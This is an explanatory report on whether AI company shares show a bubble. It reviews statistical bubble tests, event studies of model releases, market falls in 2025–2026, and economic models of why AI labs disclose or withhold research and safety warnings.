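Wang and Chen argue against a single verdict on "AI", and these differences between companies support their case. They divide the industry into layers and suggest different warning signs for each. Chip makers may be counting duplicate orders that customers placed during a shortage and will later cancel. A cloud company may be building mainly to avoid losing customers, and may earn little on the investment. A lab's sales may grow while computing costs use up its margin. An application company may be selling little more than access to another company's model, which customers can easily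 replace.

For each layer, Wang and Chen would combine five kinds of evidence:

- how much of a company's business really depends on AI
- what the company is worth under several scenarios
- whether its price is explosive
- whether publicity and share sales are growing faster than the business
- whether its capital spending can pay for itself

They would then label the layer a buildout, a boom, a bubble risk or a fragile bubble. One useful suggestion is to run GSADF on the gap between price and estimated value, so that a price rising in line with profits doesn't count as a bubble.

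Wang and Chen propose a study but ran none of its tests, and they state that their paper "does not invent empirical results." They also give no numerical rule for turning five kinds of evidence into one of four labels, so two analysts could label the same company differently. Their first hypothesis, about which layers are most bubble-like, is close to the conclusion they reached by informally weighing published evidence.

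Sarkar and Wells found many of the clearest explosive prices among chip companies, where Wang and Chen see the strongest profits. These findings are compatible, because an explosive price can still be justified.

### Looking for a bubble in scientific citations

Research activity might give an earlier warning of a bubble than share prices. *Examining the Relationship between Scientific Publishing Activity and Hype-Driven Financial Bubbles* (Chelikavada and Bennett, 2025) compares the dot-com years 1994–2001 with 2017–2024. It starts from influential papers, such as early work on the World Wide Web and the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It then collects the papers that cited these, the papers that cited those, and so on, and maps which authors cited one another each year.

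In the dot-com years, groups of authors who often cited one another became smaller on average, while the network as a whole became more tightly connected. In the AI years, the groups grew and the network became looser. Chelikavada and Bennett also trained a model to recognise influential dot-com authors and applied it to the AI network. Only 1,964 of 285,773 AI authors, about 0.7%, closely resembled them. The training data had labelled the top 1% of dot-com authors as influential, so this share is little evidence of unusual hype.

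They also trained a model on monthly market data from 1994–2001, divided into the years before the dot-com bubble, its build-up and its burst. When they applied it to the AI years, it classified 2020–21 as a build-up and 2023 as a burst, though no AI crash happened in 2023. For this result, the model used only a measure of expected market volatility and data on IPOs. With the main share indexes, it could not separate the phases coherently.

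A third analysis did find a link in the AI years between network measures and index returns 12 months later. The same indexes showed no such link in the dot-com years. But each period has only eight yearly networks, so almost any steady trend can correlate with a rising market. Chelikavada and Bennett conclude that dot-com patterns do not apply to AI, and that there is either no AI bubble or a new kind of bubble.

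The study was unlikely to settle whether AI shares are in a bubble. The database returned at most 200 citing papers for each paper, so it left out many citations of the most influential papers, such as the transformer paper, which has tens of thousands. Chelikavada and Bennett think this mattered little because few papers have more than 200 citations. The model was also trained on only one bubble, so it can't separate what is typical of bubbles from what was typical of the 1990s. Scientists now publish far more, which changes citation networks whether or not investors are overexcited. The market data covered whole indexes, so the share prices of banks, shops and oil producers could mask a bubble in a few AI companies.

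### Why an explosive price can be fair

Suppose investors are certain that a new technology will bring them $100 in ten years. At a 10% required return, that payment is worth $38.55 now and $42.41 a year from now. Its value grows by 10% a year until the money arrives, as a rational bubble does, so a test based on prices alone can't distinguish the two.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, simulated markets with no bubble, in which a new technology speeds up dividend growth for some years and then fades. A test that should have given a false alarm 5% of the time did so in 93% of the simulations when applied to prices, and in all of them when applied to the ratio of prices to dividends.

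They then tried to remove the effect of technology from real prices. Using data from 2006–2019, they estimated how the Nasdaq moved with investment in information technology, productivity and patents. They used this relationship to predict the index for 2020–2025, then tested the gap between the actual and predicted values for signs of a bubble. The result was −0.275, far below the 1.81 needed even for weak evidence. The same approach left a weak sign of a bubble in the dot-com years, from December 1999 to March 2000, though it disappeared in some versions of the analysis. For individual companies, they used revenue and research spending per share instead.

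| | Basele and colleagues, December 2022 to January 2025 | Sarkar and Wells, 2022–2026 | Chen and colleagues, prices alone | Chen and colleagues, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq | Explosive | No (2020–2026) | Not in the AI years | Not in the AI years |
| Nvidia | Explosive | Explosive | Explosive | No |
| Alphabet | Explosive | Explosive | Explosive | No |
| Microsoft | Explosive | No | Explosive | No |
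| Amazon | Explosive | No | No | No |
| Meta | Explosive | No | No | No |
| Tesla | Explosive | No | Explosive | Explosive |
| Apple | No | No | No | Explosive |

The adjustment has a serious weakness, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge. If high share prices encourage companies to build data centres, part of the investment they subtract is a product of the bubble. Between 2020 and 2025, the Nasdaq was on average about 17% below the level their model predicted, because investment and the other measures had grown so quickly. This is not reassuring if companies are building too much. Finding a bubble after the adjustment is therefore stronger evidence than finding none.

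These tests can show that a price accelerated and roughly when. An investor still needs an estimate of future profits to decide whether the price was too high.

### The labs have too little price history

For most of the AI boom, the leading labs had no daily share prices of their own. OpenAI and Anthropic had only occasional prices from funding rounds, far too few for these tests.

By 4 December 2026, Anthropic's newly listed shares had eleven closing prices. The usual formula for the minimum window, as a share of T observations, is 0.01 + 1.8/√T. For eleven prices, that gives six days, which is too short to estimate ρ with any confidence. Sarkar and Wells count an episode only if it lasts at least two months above the threshold. Similarly, they left Palantir out of their 2018–2020 analysis because it had listed only in September 2020.

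After a year of trading, Anthropic will have about 250 daily prices, enough to run GSADF with a minimum window of 31 days. But Anthropic went public in the middle of the AI boom, so its shares have no earlier period to compare with. Chen and colleagues had 14 years of prices from before the AI rally, so they could estimate a normal relationship between technology and the Nasdaq.

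## How markets react to news about AI capabilities and AI revenue

If investors ignored news about what AI can do, an AI lab and its shareholders would gain little from timing or exaggerating it, even if the lab badly needed money. Economists usually test whether news moves prices with an event study, which compares how prices moved around the date of the news with how they would normally have moved.

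### How an event study works

The usual calculation is:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

β is how much the share usually moves when the market moves 1%, and α is its average return when the market doesn't move. An economist estimates both from prices before the event, often several months of them.

Suppose a listed cloud company has an α of zero and a β of 1.5. It launches a new AI model, and its shares rise 4% on a day when the market rises 2%. The market's rise alone would have lifted the shares by 3%, so the abnormal return is 1%. Adding up the abnormal returns over several days around the launch gives the cumulative abnormal return, which also includes the effect of news that leaked early or that investors took time to absorb.

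If a company's shares typically move 2% a day for unrelated reasons, a 1% abnormal return after a single launch is weak evidence that the launch moved the price. Over 29 launches, the noise in the average shrinks to 2%/√29, or about 0.37%, so an average abnormal return of 1% would be unlikely to arise by chance. But the average can still be biased if companies tend to launch models when something else is moving their shares.

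Amazon's shares rose 1.45% on 1 December 2026, the day it unveiled Ergo, an open-weight model, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026). The Nasdaq rose 1.31% that day, so if Amazon's shares normally move in line with the index, the abnormal return was only 0.14 percentage points. Amazon is so large, however, that one model could hardly change its value much. Investors clearly reacted to news of a customer the same day, when AMD rose 8.4% after the robotaxi company Waymo chose its processors.

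### Share prices around model releases

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) is the largest study of this kind, covering 65 model releases. It uses share prices to identify which companies AI affects. The study builds a weekly index of growth in AI use from the records of OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models and handles about 2% of the world's AI use. The index combines the number of tokens, the money spent and the number of users. The study then regresses each US company's share returns over the previous 13 weeks on this index and on the market. A company has high AI exposure if its shares do unusually well in weeks when AI use grows unusually fast.

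Borri and colleagues sorted about 3,400 companies into five equal groups by exposure and compared the share returns of the top and bottom groups around each release. Five leading providers (Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI) made 29 of the releases, and others made 36. In the five trading days after a leading provider's release, the most exposed companies beat the least exposed by 1.7%. After adjustment for known patterns in share returns, such as the tendency of recent winners to keep winning, the gap was 0.9% and significant only at the 10% level. The response to the other providers' releases was weaker.

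Part of the gap appeared before the releases. News of a model may have leaked, or labs may have released models when these shares were already rising.

The exposed companies also did better in weeks without a release from a leading provider. Over all 108 weeks, the top group beat the bottom one by an average of 0.60% a week, and by 0.34% when Borri and colleagues left out the release weeks. If the 29 releases fell in 29 different weeks, those weeks averaged about 1.3%, and the other 79 still supplied about 40% of the total gain. Investors may have demanded a higher return for bearing AI risk, or AI's progress may have kept surprising them, but two years in which AI did well are too few to tell which.

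The list of exposed companies is odd. AppLovin, which sells advertising software, had the highest exposure in the S&P 500, and the travel company Expedia also ranked high. AMD, which makes AI chips, was near the bottom, and technology companies as a group had an average exposure close to zero. Each estimate uses only thirteen weeks of returns, so some of the ranking is probably noise. The study is good evidence that model releases coincide with shifts in share prices, but it provides little evidence about what a lab gains from its own release, because OpenAI and Anthropic were private throughout the study period and the shares of Alphabet and Meta are mixed in with thousands of others.

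Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023), an earlier study that Borri and colleagues cite, found a larger effect from a single launch. After OpenAI introduced ChatGPT, companies whose work generative AI could affect most gained about 5% relative to those it could affect least.

### Bond yields around open and closed releases

Model releases may also affect the interest rates on government bonds, which partly depend on how people expect the economy to change. Someone who expects to be far richer in 20 years has less reason to save now, and so does someone who expects humanity to be extinct by then. If AI progress made either future seem more likely, investors would demand higher yields on long-term bonds.

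Andrews and Farboodi (2025) found the opposite. They studied releases by the leading labs, nearly all of them closed models, which customers can use but not download. According to Björkegren's (2026) summary of their results in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, long-term US yields tended to fall around these releases. The estimated falls for 2023–24 add up to 1.5 percentage points, when yields averaged about 4.25%. In Andrews and Farboodi's model, a fall of that size means investors cut their estimate of yearly consumption growth by 0.6 to 3 percentage points, or their estimate of the yearly chance of extreme abundance or extinction by 3 percentage points. This is hard to reconcile with public forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive, which were getting earlier at the time.

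Björkegren added open-weight models, for a total of 24 closed and 23 open releases between late 2022 and 2025. From 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after, yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the typical closed release and rose by about the same amount around the typical open one. Across all 47 releases, the effect was roughly zero.

Björkegren mentions three possibilities. Investors might think closed models will enrich a few companies while open ones spread the gains more widely. They might also expect many businesses to borrow to run open models on their own computers, which would push yields up. Or the release dates may happen to coincide with other news that moved bonds.

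That last possibility deserves weight. The period had about 680 trading days and the 47 windows of 31 days total 1,457 days, so the average day falls in about two windows. Björkegren's regressions allow for the overlap but still assume that release dates are unrelated to everything else that affects yields. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference in how yields moved around releases of strong and weak models, or of models close to the frontier and far behind it. If news about capabilities were moving yields, the better models should have moved them more.

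### DeepSeek and the software companies

Average market reactions can hide a few large ones. The best-known followed the release of R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, on 20 January 2025. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, reducing its market value by about $590 billion, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. The Nasdaq fell about 3%. DeepSeek had trained a model close to the best American ones with comparatively little computing power, and investors worried that AI companies would need fewer chips.

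The timing is strange because R1 had been public for a week, and Nvidia's shares had risen in that week. DeepSeek's claim to have spent less than $6 million on the final training run of an earlier model had been public since December. The main change over the weekend was that DeepSeek got more attention, as its app reached the top of Apple's US download chart. Some investors may also have needed the week to work out what the model meant for chip sales. Nvidia regained over two-fifths of the loss the next day but didn't close above its earlier price until June, and by then shares had also fallen and recovered over US tariffs.

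Several companies' share prices fell in February 2026 after announcements by Anthropic. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal databases, fell about 16% on 3 February, days after Anthropic released tools for legal and other office work. On 20 February Anthropic introduced a tool that searches software for security flaws, and the security company CrowdStrike fell about 8%. IBM fell 13% three days later, after Anthropic described how Claude could help modernise programs written in COBOL, an old language that many banks still run on IBM's machines.

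Other news could explain part of these falls. Software shares had been falling for weeks after disappointing results at SAP and ServiceNow. On the day of IBM's fall, investors were also reacting to new US tariffs and to a widely read essay about a hypothetical recession caused by AI. And little in the COBOL announcement was new, because IBM had been selling an AI tool for the same job since 2023.

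In all these cases, the shares that moved belonged to suppliers or competitors of the announcing lab. The falls suggest that investors take lab announcements seriously, sometimes more than the content deserves, but don't show how much the lab itself gained.

### A share price that quadrupled on old news

The clearest evidence that attention alone can move a share price comes from *Contagious Speculation and a Cure for Cancer* (Huberman and Regev, 2001), a study of EntreMed, a small biotechnology company with rights to a cancer treatment that had shrunk tumours in mice. *Nature* published the tumour research in November 1997. The *New York Times* covered it on an inside page, and EntreMed's shares rose 28% to $15.25.

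By Friday 1 May 1998, EntreMed's shares were back at about $12. That Sunday, the *Times* ran a front-page story about the same research. The shares opened on Monday at $85 and closed near $52, more than four times Friday's price. They stayed above $30 for the next three weeks, and shares in other biotechnology companies rose too. In November, the *Wall Street Journal* reported on its front page that other laboratories had failed to reproduce the results. EntreMed's shares fell 24% in a day but still closed at about twice their price before the *Times* story.

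Huberman and Regev conclude that public enthusiasm permanently raised EntreMed's share price, even though the story contained no new information. It is hard to believe that the *Times*'s few quotations from famous scientists praising the work were worth three times as much as the company, even if their endorsement was itself news. EntreMed was tiny, so a modest number of excited buyers could move its price. Buyers would need far more money to do the same to a company worth over a trillion dollars.

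The case matters for AI labs because the research was real. A company could get the same effect by getting a true result onto the front page.

### Alphabet's results in October 2026

Revenue news can move the share prices of even the largest companies. Alphabet published its third-quarter results after the market closed on 28 October 2026, and its shares fell more than 10% within hours (Huamani, 2026, *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*). They closed the next day 12.6% lower, which *Alphabet’s stock has worst day in over 20 years* (Associated Press, 2026) calls their worst day since trading began. *Google parent Alphabet suffers nearly $500B Wall Street wipeout* (Miller, 2026) puts the loss at nearly $500 billion.

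The cause is easier to identify here than in most cases. Alphabet's shares began to fall right after the results came out. The S&P 500 lost only 0.3% the next day, and four out of five companies in it rose, so the wider market's decline explains almost none of Alphabet's fall. Long-term interest rates also fell, which usually helps share prices.

It is harder to say which part of the results made Alphabet's shares fall. Revenue grew 25% to $127.58 billion, 0.3% below analysts' forecasts. Revenue at Google Cloud, which rents out computing for AI, more than doubled. But Alphabet earned $2.12 a share against a forecast of about $3.01. A loss on its investments in other companies accounted for 55 cents of the shortfall. Without that loss, earnings would still have been about 11% below the forecast. Search advertising grew more slowly than some analysts had expected, which worried investors who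 think AI chatbots will replace search. Alphabet also spent more than $51 billion on property and equipment. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks fall as Alphabet tumble reignites AI spending worries* (2026) puts its free cash flow for the quarter at minus $9.07 billion.

Customer demand for AI was therefore the best news in the report, but investors sold the shares because of the other news in it. Alphabet also announced that week that its Gemini app had reached a billion users, but this didn't raise the share price either.

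Alphabet's 12.6% fall and the 1.7% gap around model releases don't show that investors care far more about money than about capabilities. The 1.7% is an average over 29 events and hundreds of companies, while Alphabet's fall is well known because it was so large. A proper test would compare every model launch with every quarterly report, including the unremarkable ones.

### The market fall of autumn 2026

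Alphabet's fall came during a longer market decline. Between 6 October and 20 November 2026, Nvidia's shares fell 47.5%, the Nasdaq 17.9% and the S&P 500 11.6%, according to Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*. Many investors had hoped that Anthropic's IPO would end the slide, but the S&P 500 fell 2% on the day of the debut and 3.7% the day after, when Anthropic's shares lost 8.5%. Anthropic's shares closed at $81.91 on 24 November, below the IPO price of $83, according to Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*. Inquisitr (2026) found no clear cause for that day's drop, in *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off*.

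Some explanations for the decline concern the economics of AI. Baker blames slowing revenue growth and cheap rival models, and calls the plunge "a good beginning." Landymore (2026), in *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble*, points to business customers' tighter limits on AI spending.

But a lot else happened in those weeks:

- Inflation was rising, and traders thought it nearly certain that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates in December, which hurts shares priced on distant profits most.
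- Nvidia was dealing with a scandal over its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and on 20 November Reuters reported that the SEC was investigating its accounting.
- In the November elections, voters backed local bans on new data centres.
- Investors needed cash to buy Anthropic's shares. "That money is coming from somewhere," the fund manager Jed Ellerbroek commented in The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends sharply lower as Anthropic’s debut fails* (2026), and warned against reading much into that day's prices.

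Looking at which shares fell on a given day helps to separate these causes. Worries about AI spending should mainly lower technology shares, while an expected rate rise should lower nearly all shares. The figures for 19 November come from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as Anthropic debut fails to lift AI trade* (2026), and those for 4 December from 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Down 1.4% as Nasdaq Leads a Broad Tech Retreat* (2026).

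| Day in 2026 | S&P 500 | Nasdaq | Where the losses were | Likely main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 October | −0.3% | −1.4% | Alphabet and other technology companies; most shares rose | Alphabet's results and AI spending |
| 19 November | −2.0% | −2.3% | All 11 sectors, with health care and consumer companies among the worst | Interest rates |
| 20 November | −3.7% | −5.3% | Technology most of all; Nvidia fell 14% | Mixed: AI worries and Nvidia's own troubles |
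| 4 December | −1.4% | −2.3% | Mostly technology; the Dow Jones index fell 0.7% | Unclear, though AI shares led the fall |

The headlines presenting the 19 November fall as a verdict on Anthropic were probably misleading. AI worries look more important over the whole period. If Nvidia normally moves twice as much as the S&P 500, the index's decline accounts for about 23 percentage points of Nvidia's 47.5% fall, leaving about 24 to explain. That remainder understates the role of AI, because AI companies make up a large part of the index. But it also includes the effects of the scandal and the accounting investigation, which daily prices can't separate from doubts about AI.

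Nvidia raised its 2027 revenue forecast in the week of the IPO, but the slide continued and its shares fell. Investors may have cared more about whether its customers could keep paying than about how much they had ordered.

### Research papers and the announcing lab's own shares

None of these studies measures how a research paper affects the share price of the lab that published it, which is the effect that matters most for a lab's incentive to publicise research. A model release combines evidence of capability with a new product, prices and marketing, so investors may be reacting to expected sales. A research paper offers only evidence of capability, so its effect could be quite different.

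Economists could already test whether Google DeepMind's papers affect Alphabet's share price, using two decades of price data. But Alphabet's shares also respond to news about search, advertising and cloud computing, so the effect of any one paper is likely to be small. OpenAI is still private, so it has no daily share price to test.

Anthropic's shares are difficult to use in event studies because they have a short trading history and have been very volatile. If they move 5% on a typical day for unrelated reasons, an economist would need about 100 announcements to detect an average effect of 1%. If daily moves fall to 2%, 16 announcements would be enough. At the price of 24 November, a 1% rise was worth about $15 billion to Anthropic's shareholders, so publicity could be very valuable to them long before there were enough announcements for an event study to detect its effect.

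## Economic models of what a company under financial pressure discloses

Economic models can show what a company that needs investors would gain by publishing research or staying silent, even when there is too little data to measure how a research announcement affects a lab's share price. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) opens with an investor considering a new share offering. The company's officers present audited accounts, a profit forecast and an impressive demonstration of new technology. The investor knows that the officers chose what to show and has to guess what they left out.

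### Why silence can be bad news

Suppose investors are valuing Tarn, the invented AI lab from earlier sections, and two rival labs called Fell and Beck. Each lab has privately tested its next model. If investors saw the results, they would value Fell at $8 billion, Tarn at $5 billion and Beck at $2 billion. Investors know these three values but not which lab has which. Publishing is free, anyone can check the results, and nobody can lie.

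If all three labs stay silent, investors value each at the average, $5 billion. Fell publishes because doing so raises its valuation. Investors then value the two silent labs at their average, $3.5 billion, and Tarn publishes too because it is worth more than that. Beck is now the only silent lab, so investors can infer that its results are the worst.

Economists call this unravelling. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) showed that it happens even with a single seller. Grossman's example is a box of up to 100 apples. If the seller says it contains at least six, a sensible buyer concludes that it contains exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". By the same logic, when a lab announces that its run-rate revenue has passed $30 billion, investors should assume it is only just above $30 billion.

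AI labs don't publish everything they know, so at least one of the assumptions must fail for them. One candidate is the assumption that everyone agrees on what counts as good news. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) discusses companies that stay silent because they are unsure what their audience wants. A lab whose model is good at hacking has this problem, since some investors will see a more capable product and others a risk of lawsuits.

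### When publishing helps rivals

Competitors read a lab's papers too. In 1983 the accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia published a model in which disclosing anything reduces the company's value by a fixed amount, as Zhu describes in *Verrecchia (1983)*.

Suppose that amount is $2 billion. Fell still publishes, because it would be worth $6 billion after publishing and only $3.5 billion if it stayed silent. But Tarn would be worth only $3 billion after publishing, so it now stays silent, as Beck does, and investors value each of them at $3.5 billion. Investors are as suspicious as before, but they can no longer conclude from a lab's silence that it has the worst results.

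With many labs whose values are spread evenly, there is a simple rule for which ones publish. A lab at the threshold gets the same price either way:

threshold − cost = (lowest value + threshold) / 2

so threshold = lowest value + 2 × cost. (This leaves out the discount for risk in Verrecchia's version.) If values run from $2 billion to $8 billion and publishing costs $2 billion, only labs worth more than $6 billion publish. At a cost of $3 billion, nobody does.

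A fixed cost of publishing fits AI research poorly, because a lab's best results are often the most useful to its competitors. If publishing would cost Fell $5 billion, Fell stays silent. The average value of the silent labs is then $5 billion, and even a tiny cost keeps Tarn silent too. A strong lab's silence therefore raises the value assigned to weaker labs that also stay silent.

### When investors don't know what there is to disclose

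Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold even information that wouldn't help competitors, such as forecasts of company earnings. One possible reason is that investors can't tell whether a silent manager has anything to disclose.

Return to the case where publishing is free, but suppose each of the three labs has only a 50% chance of having finished its tests. Fell and Tarn publish if they have results. A silent lab has either not finished, in which case it is worth $5 billion on average, or it is Beck with bad results. The first possibility is three times as likely as the second, so investors value a silent lab at:

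0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 2 = $4.25 billion

Beck gains $2.25 billion by hiding its results. If each lab had a 90% chance of having finished, a silent lab would be valued at only $2.75 billion, and Beck would gain $0.75 billion.

A company benefits most from hiding a bad result when nobody expected a result. If every lab publishes its score on a well-known benchmark, a missing score stands out. But outsiders rarely know which experiments a lab has run, so they don't notice when one goes unreported. A lab that tries to prove 50 conjectures can truthfully announce the two it proved, and investors may never learn about the other 48.

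Limited attention has a similar effect. In Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981), a salesman has several facts about a product but the buyer can absorb only some of them, so the salesman presents the most favourable ones. The buyer understands this and assumes that each missing fact is no better than the worst one presented. Suppose a lab tests a model on ten benchmarks and announces its three best scores, 90, 85 and 80. Investors correctly conclude that the other seven are 80 or lower, but they can't tell whether the model scored 78 on all seven or 30.

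In Milgrom's model, the buyer knows how many facts the salesman has. Milgrom suggested relaxing this assumption but left that to later work. The assumption seems particularly bad for AI labs, which can run thousands of experiments and choose which to write up.

### Claims that nobody can check

Unravelling also depends on claims that outsiders can verify. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A patient can check where the doctor trained, but "best" is too vague to test. Grossman's partial solution is a warranty. A buyer who can't judge how well a car is built can still see whether it breaks down, and a maker of bad cars can't afford to promise free repairs.

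Schmidbauer (2014), in *New and Improved*, models products that buyers can judge only after trying them. At first, buyers see only whether the company has modified the product. They correctly expect modified products to be better on average, which gives a company a reason to present its product as new and improved even when the change is trivial or harmful. Buyers find out which improvements were real before they decide whether to buy again.

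Customers who try a new AI model can quickly tell if it is only a weak improvement, but investors who buy shares because of a demonstration may wait years to learn what it was worth. Some claims are also much easier to check than others. Mathematicians or proof-checking software can confirm that a proof is correct, though they can't tell from the proof how many attempts failed or how much computing the search used. Claims about what a lab's unreleased model can do, or what its models will do in three years, are harder to check.

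### Paying for money with secrets

A company that needs money can convince investors by showing them a valuable secret, but competitors may then learn it too. *Innovation and Communication* (Bhattacharya and Ritter, 1983) models a company that can prove its worth only through signals that are also useful to its competitors. In an earlier version with the same title (Bhattacharya and Ritter, 1980), the company issues new shares to pay for an innovation that it can't fully disclose. It discloses part of the innovation, and investors judge the rest from how much the company was willing to reveal.

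A simplified example shows why disclosure can be worthwhile. A lab called Tarn has a new training method. With the money to use it, Tarn would be worth $10 billion if the method is good and $5 billion if it is bad. Tarn knows that the method is good, but investors assume it is bad unless they see evidence otherwise. A lab with a bad method has no convincing evidence to show them.

| | Raising $0.5 billion | Raising $1 billion |
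|---|---|---|
| Share of Tarn sold if it reveals nothing | 10% | 20% |
| What existing owners keep | $9.0 billion | $8.0 billion |
| Share sold if investors know the method is good | 5% | 10% |
| What existing owners keep, before any damage from rivals | $9.5 billion | $9.0 billion |
| Most damage from rivals that Tarn would accept | $0.5 billion | $1.0 billion |

More generally:

largest acceptable damage = money raised × (value if good / value if bad − 1)

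A lab that needs twice as much money will accept twice as much damage from revealing its research. A lab raising money will also reveal more when investors see a bigger difference between a leading lab and an ordinary one. A lab that can fund its research from sales has no fundraising reason to reveal anything.

AI labs can limit how much a disclosure helps competitors by publishing a result without the method behind it. A benchmark score or a proof is good evidence that a model is capable, but it reveals little about how to build one. This may be part of the reason labs publicise striking results, though it is hard to separate from pride. Even so, knowing that something is possible can help a rival. OpenAI reported that it had started a project on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. *When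 Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) uses this as evidence that labs respond to signs of each other's progress.

### Favouring what investors can see

Financial pressure may affect what a company works on, as well as what it reveals. *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) models managers who care partly about today's share price. Investors use this year's earnings to predict future ones, but they can't see whether a manager raised this year's earnings by neglecting work that would have raised later earnings, such as looking after customers. A manager who does this is in effect borrowing from next year's earnings at a bad interest rate.

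How bad a rate will the manager accept? In Stein's model, the most that a manager will give up next year for an extra dollar today is:

(1 + r) / (1 − π) × (1 + π × w / r)

Here r is the yearly return that investors require, and π is the fraction of shares that the manager expects to sell at today's price. The weight w, between 0 and 1, measures how much investors raise their forecast of each future year's earnings when this year's rise by a dollar. With r at 10%, the results are:

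| Fraction sold at today's price (π) | Weight on current earnings (w) | Most the manager gives up next year for $1 today |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Any | $1.10 |
| 10% | 0.1 | $1.34 |
| 10% | 0.5 | $1.83 |
| 20% | 0.5 | $2.75 |

The first row shows the sensible rate, and anything above $1.10 is waste. The waste grows when the manager has to sell more shares, so a company that needs money from investors is under more pressure than one with plenty of cash.

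Inflated earnings do not fool investors, who estimate how much managers have added and subtract it. But they would subtract the same amount from an honest manager's figures. If investors expect every company to add $10 million, one that honestly reports $100 million looks as if it earned $90 million. Each manager therefore has a reason to keep inflating earnings, even though all of them would be better off if everyone stopped.

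Stein was responding to the economist Michael Jensen, who thought that pressure from investors mostly keeps managers from wasting money. Jensen pointed out that share prices tend to rise when companies announce new investments, which suggested that investors don't care only about the short term. Stein replied that managers under pressure approve only exceptionally good projects, so investors are right to welcome the ones that are announced. Similarly, a rise in a lab's share price after a research announcement wouldn't show that the lab was doing enough research.

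The evidence for Stein's theory is mixed. Stein's article includes a suggestive example from a single company. Analog Devices, a chip company, set up a subsidiary to invest in small technology firms, whose losses didn't at first appear in Analog Devices' accounts. An accounting change in 1985 added those losses, and the company's yearly investment in such firms fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, while its own research spending kept growing. *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior* (2026) cites surveys and anecdotes in which pressure to meet earnings targets discourages long-term investment, but notes a lack of good large-scale evidence that this greatly reduces companies' long-run value.

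The theory also fits young companies less well, because their current earnings are a poor guide to their future. A fund manager joked to Stein about technology start-ups, "We don't worry about current earnings—until they turn positive." Anthropic made its first reported operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, so it may now be reaching the point where investors start to worry about its current earnings.

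When a lab's earnings are still a poor guide to its future, investors need some other sign of success, and impressive research is an obvious one. If Stein's logic applies here, managers will move staff and computing towards work that will look good by the next share sale and away from work that outsiders can't easily see, which could include slow experiments and some safety research. Building data centres should suffer less, because investors can see it. Stein didn't consider research displays, so this extends his model, and nobody has tested it on AI labs.

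### Safety warnings that reveal progress

A lab that warns the public about a dangerous capability also reveals something about how advanced its AI models are. Ding's economic model shows how this could affect which labs issue warnings, with Anthropic's April 2026 warning about Claude Mythos Preview as an example.

In the model, a lab tests its system and may find verifiable evidence of a hazard. If it does, it can either stay silent or publish a warning, which helps outsiders protect themselves. A rival then decides whether to speed up its own research. The lab may be "advanced", meaning that it has reached an important milestone but the rival could still catch up. Hazards are more common at advanced labs, so a warning is a hint that the lab is ahead.

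| Symbol | Meaning | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| q | Fraction of labs with a confirmed hazard that are advanced | 0.6 |
| u | How likely the rival must think it is that the warning lab is advanced before accelerating pays | 0.5 |
| K_H | Loss to an advanced lab if the rival accelerates | 2 |
| K_L | Loss to a less advanced lab if the rival accelerates | 1 |
| b | Benefit to a lab of issuing a warning | 2 |
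| k | A lab's cost of preparing a warning, equally likely to be anything from 0 to C | Varies |
| C | Highest possible cost of preparing a warning | 5 |
| x | Fraction of warnings after which the rival accelerates | To be found |

A lab issues a warning if the benefit exceeds its cost plus the expected loss from the rival's response. An advanced lab therefore reports a fraction (b − K_H × x)/C of the hazards it finds, and a less advanced lab reports (b − K_L × x)/C. The rival's best response depends on who is reporting:

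| Rival accelerates after | Hazards that advanced labs report | Hazards that other labs report | Chance that a warning comes from an advanced lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warnings | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| Half of warnings | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| All warnings | 0% | 20% | 0% |

If the rival never accelerated, 60% of warnings would come from advanced labs. That is above the 50% it needs, so it would want to accelerate every time. If it always accelerated, advanced labs would stop issuing warnings and it would have nothing to chase. The only stable outcome is the middle row, where the rival is indifferent and accelerates half the time. Ding's general formula gives the same answer:

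x = b / [K_H + (1 − q) × u × (K_H − K_L) / (q − u)] = 2 / (2 + 2) = 0.5

The formula applies when q is greater than u, and x can't exceed 1. If q is less than u, a warning never makes accelerating worthwhile.

Advanced labs thus hide more of the hazards they find, even though every published warning is true. Someone relying only on public warnings would misjudge where the hazards are. Ding also finds that if b is no greater than K_L, a second outcome is possible, in which no lab warns because each expects its rival to treat any warning as a sign of an advanced lab.

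A larger reward for issuing warnings also makes the rival accelerate more often. If b rises from 2 to 2.8, advanced labs report 28% of hazards and others 42%, and the rival accelerates after 70% of warnings. Out of 100 hazards, warnings rise from 24 to about 34 and accelerations from 12 to about 24. Half of the warnings still come from advanced labs, so the published warnings alone would not reveal that a warning had become more likely to speed up the race.

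A confidential channel works better in this model. Suppose labs can also report privately to the people who can fix the problem, for a slightly smaller benefit of 1.8. The rival then accelerates after only 10% of public warnings. Advanced labs report 36% of hazards, including about 11 percentage points privately, and the others report 38%. This assumes that private reports never leak, which is optimistic because leaks are common in the industry.

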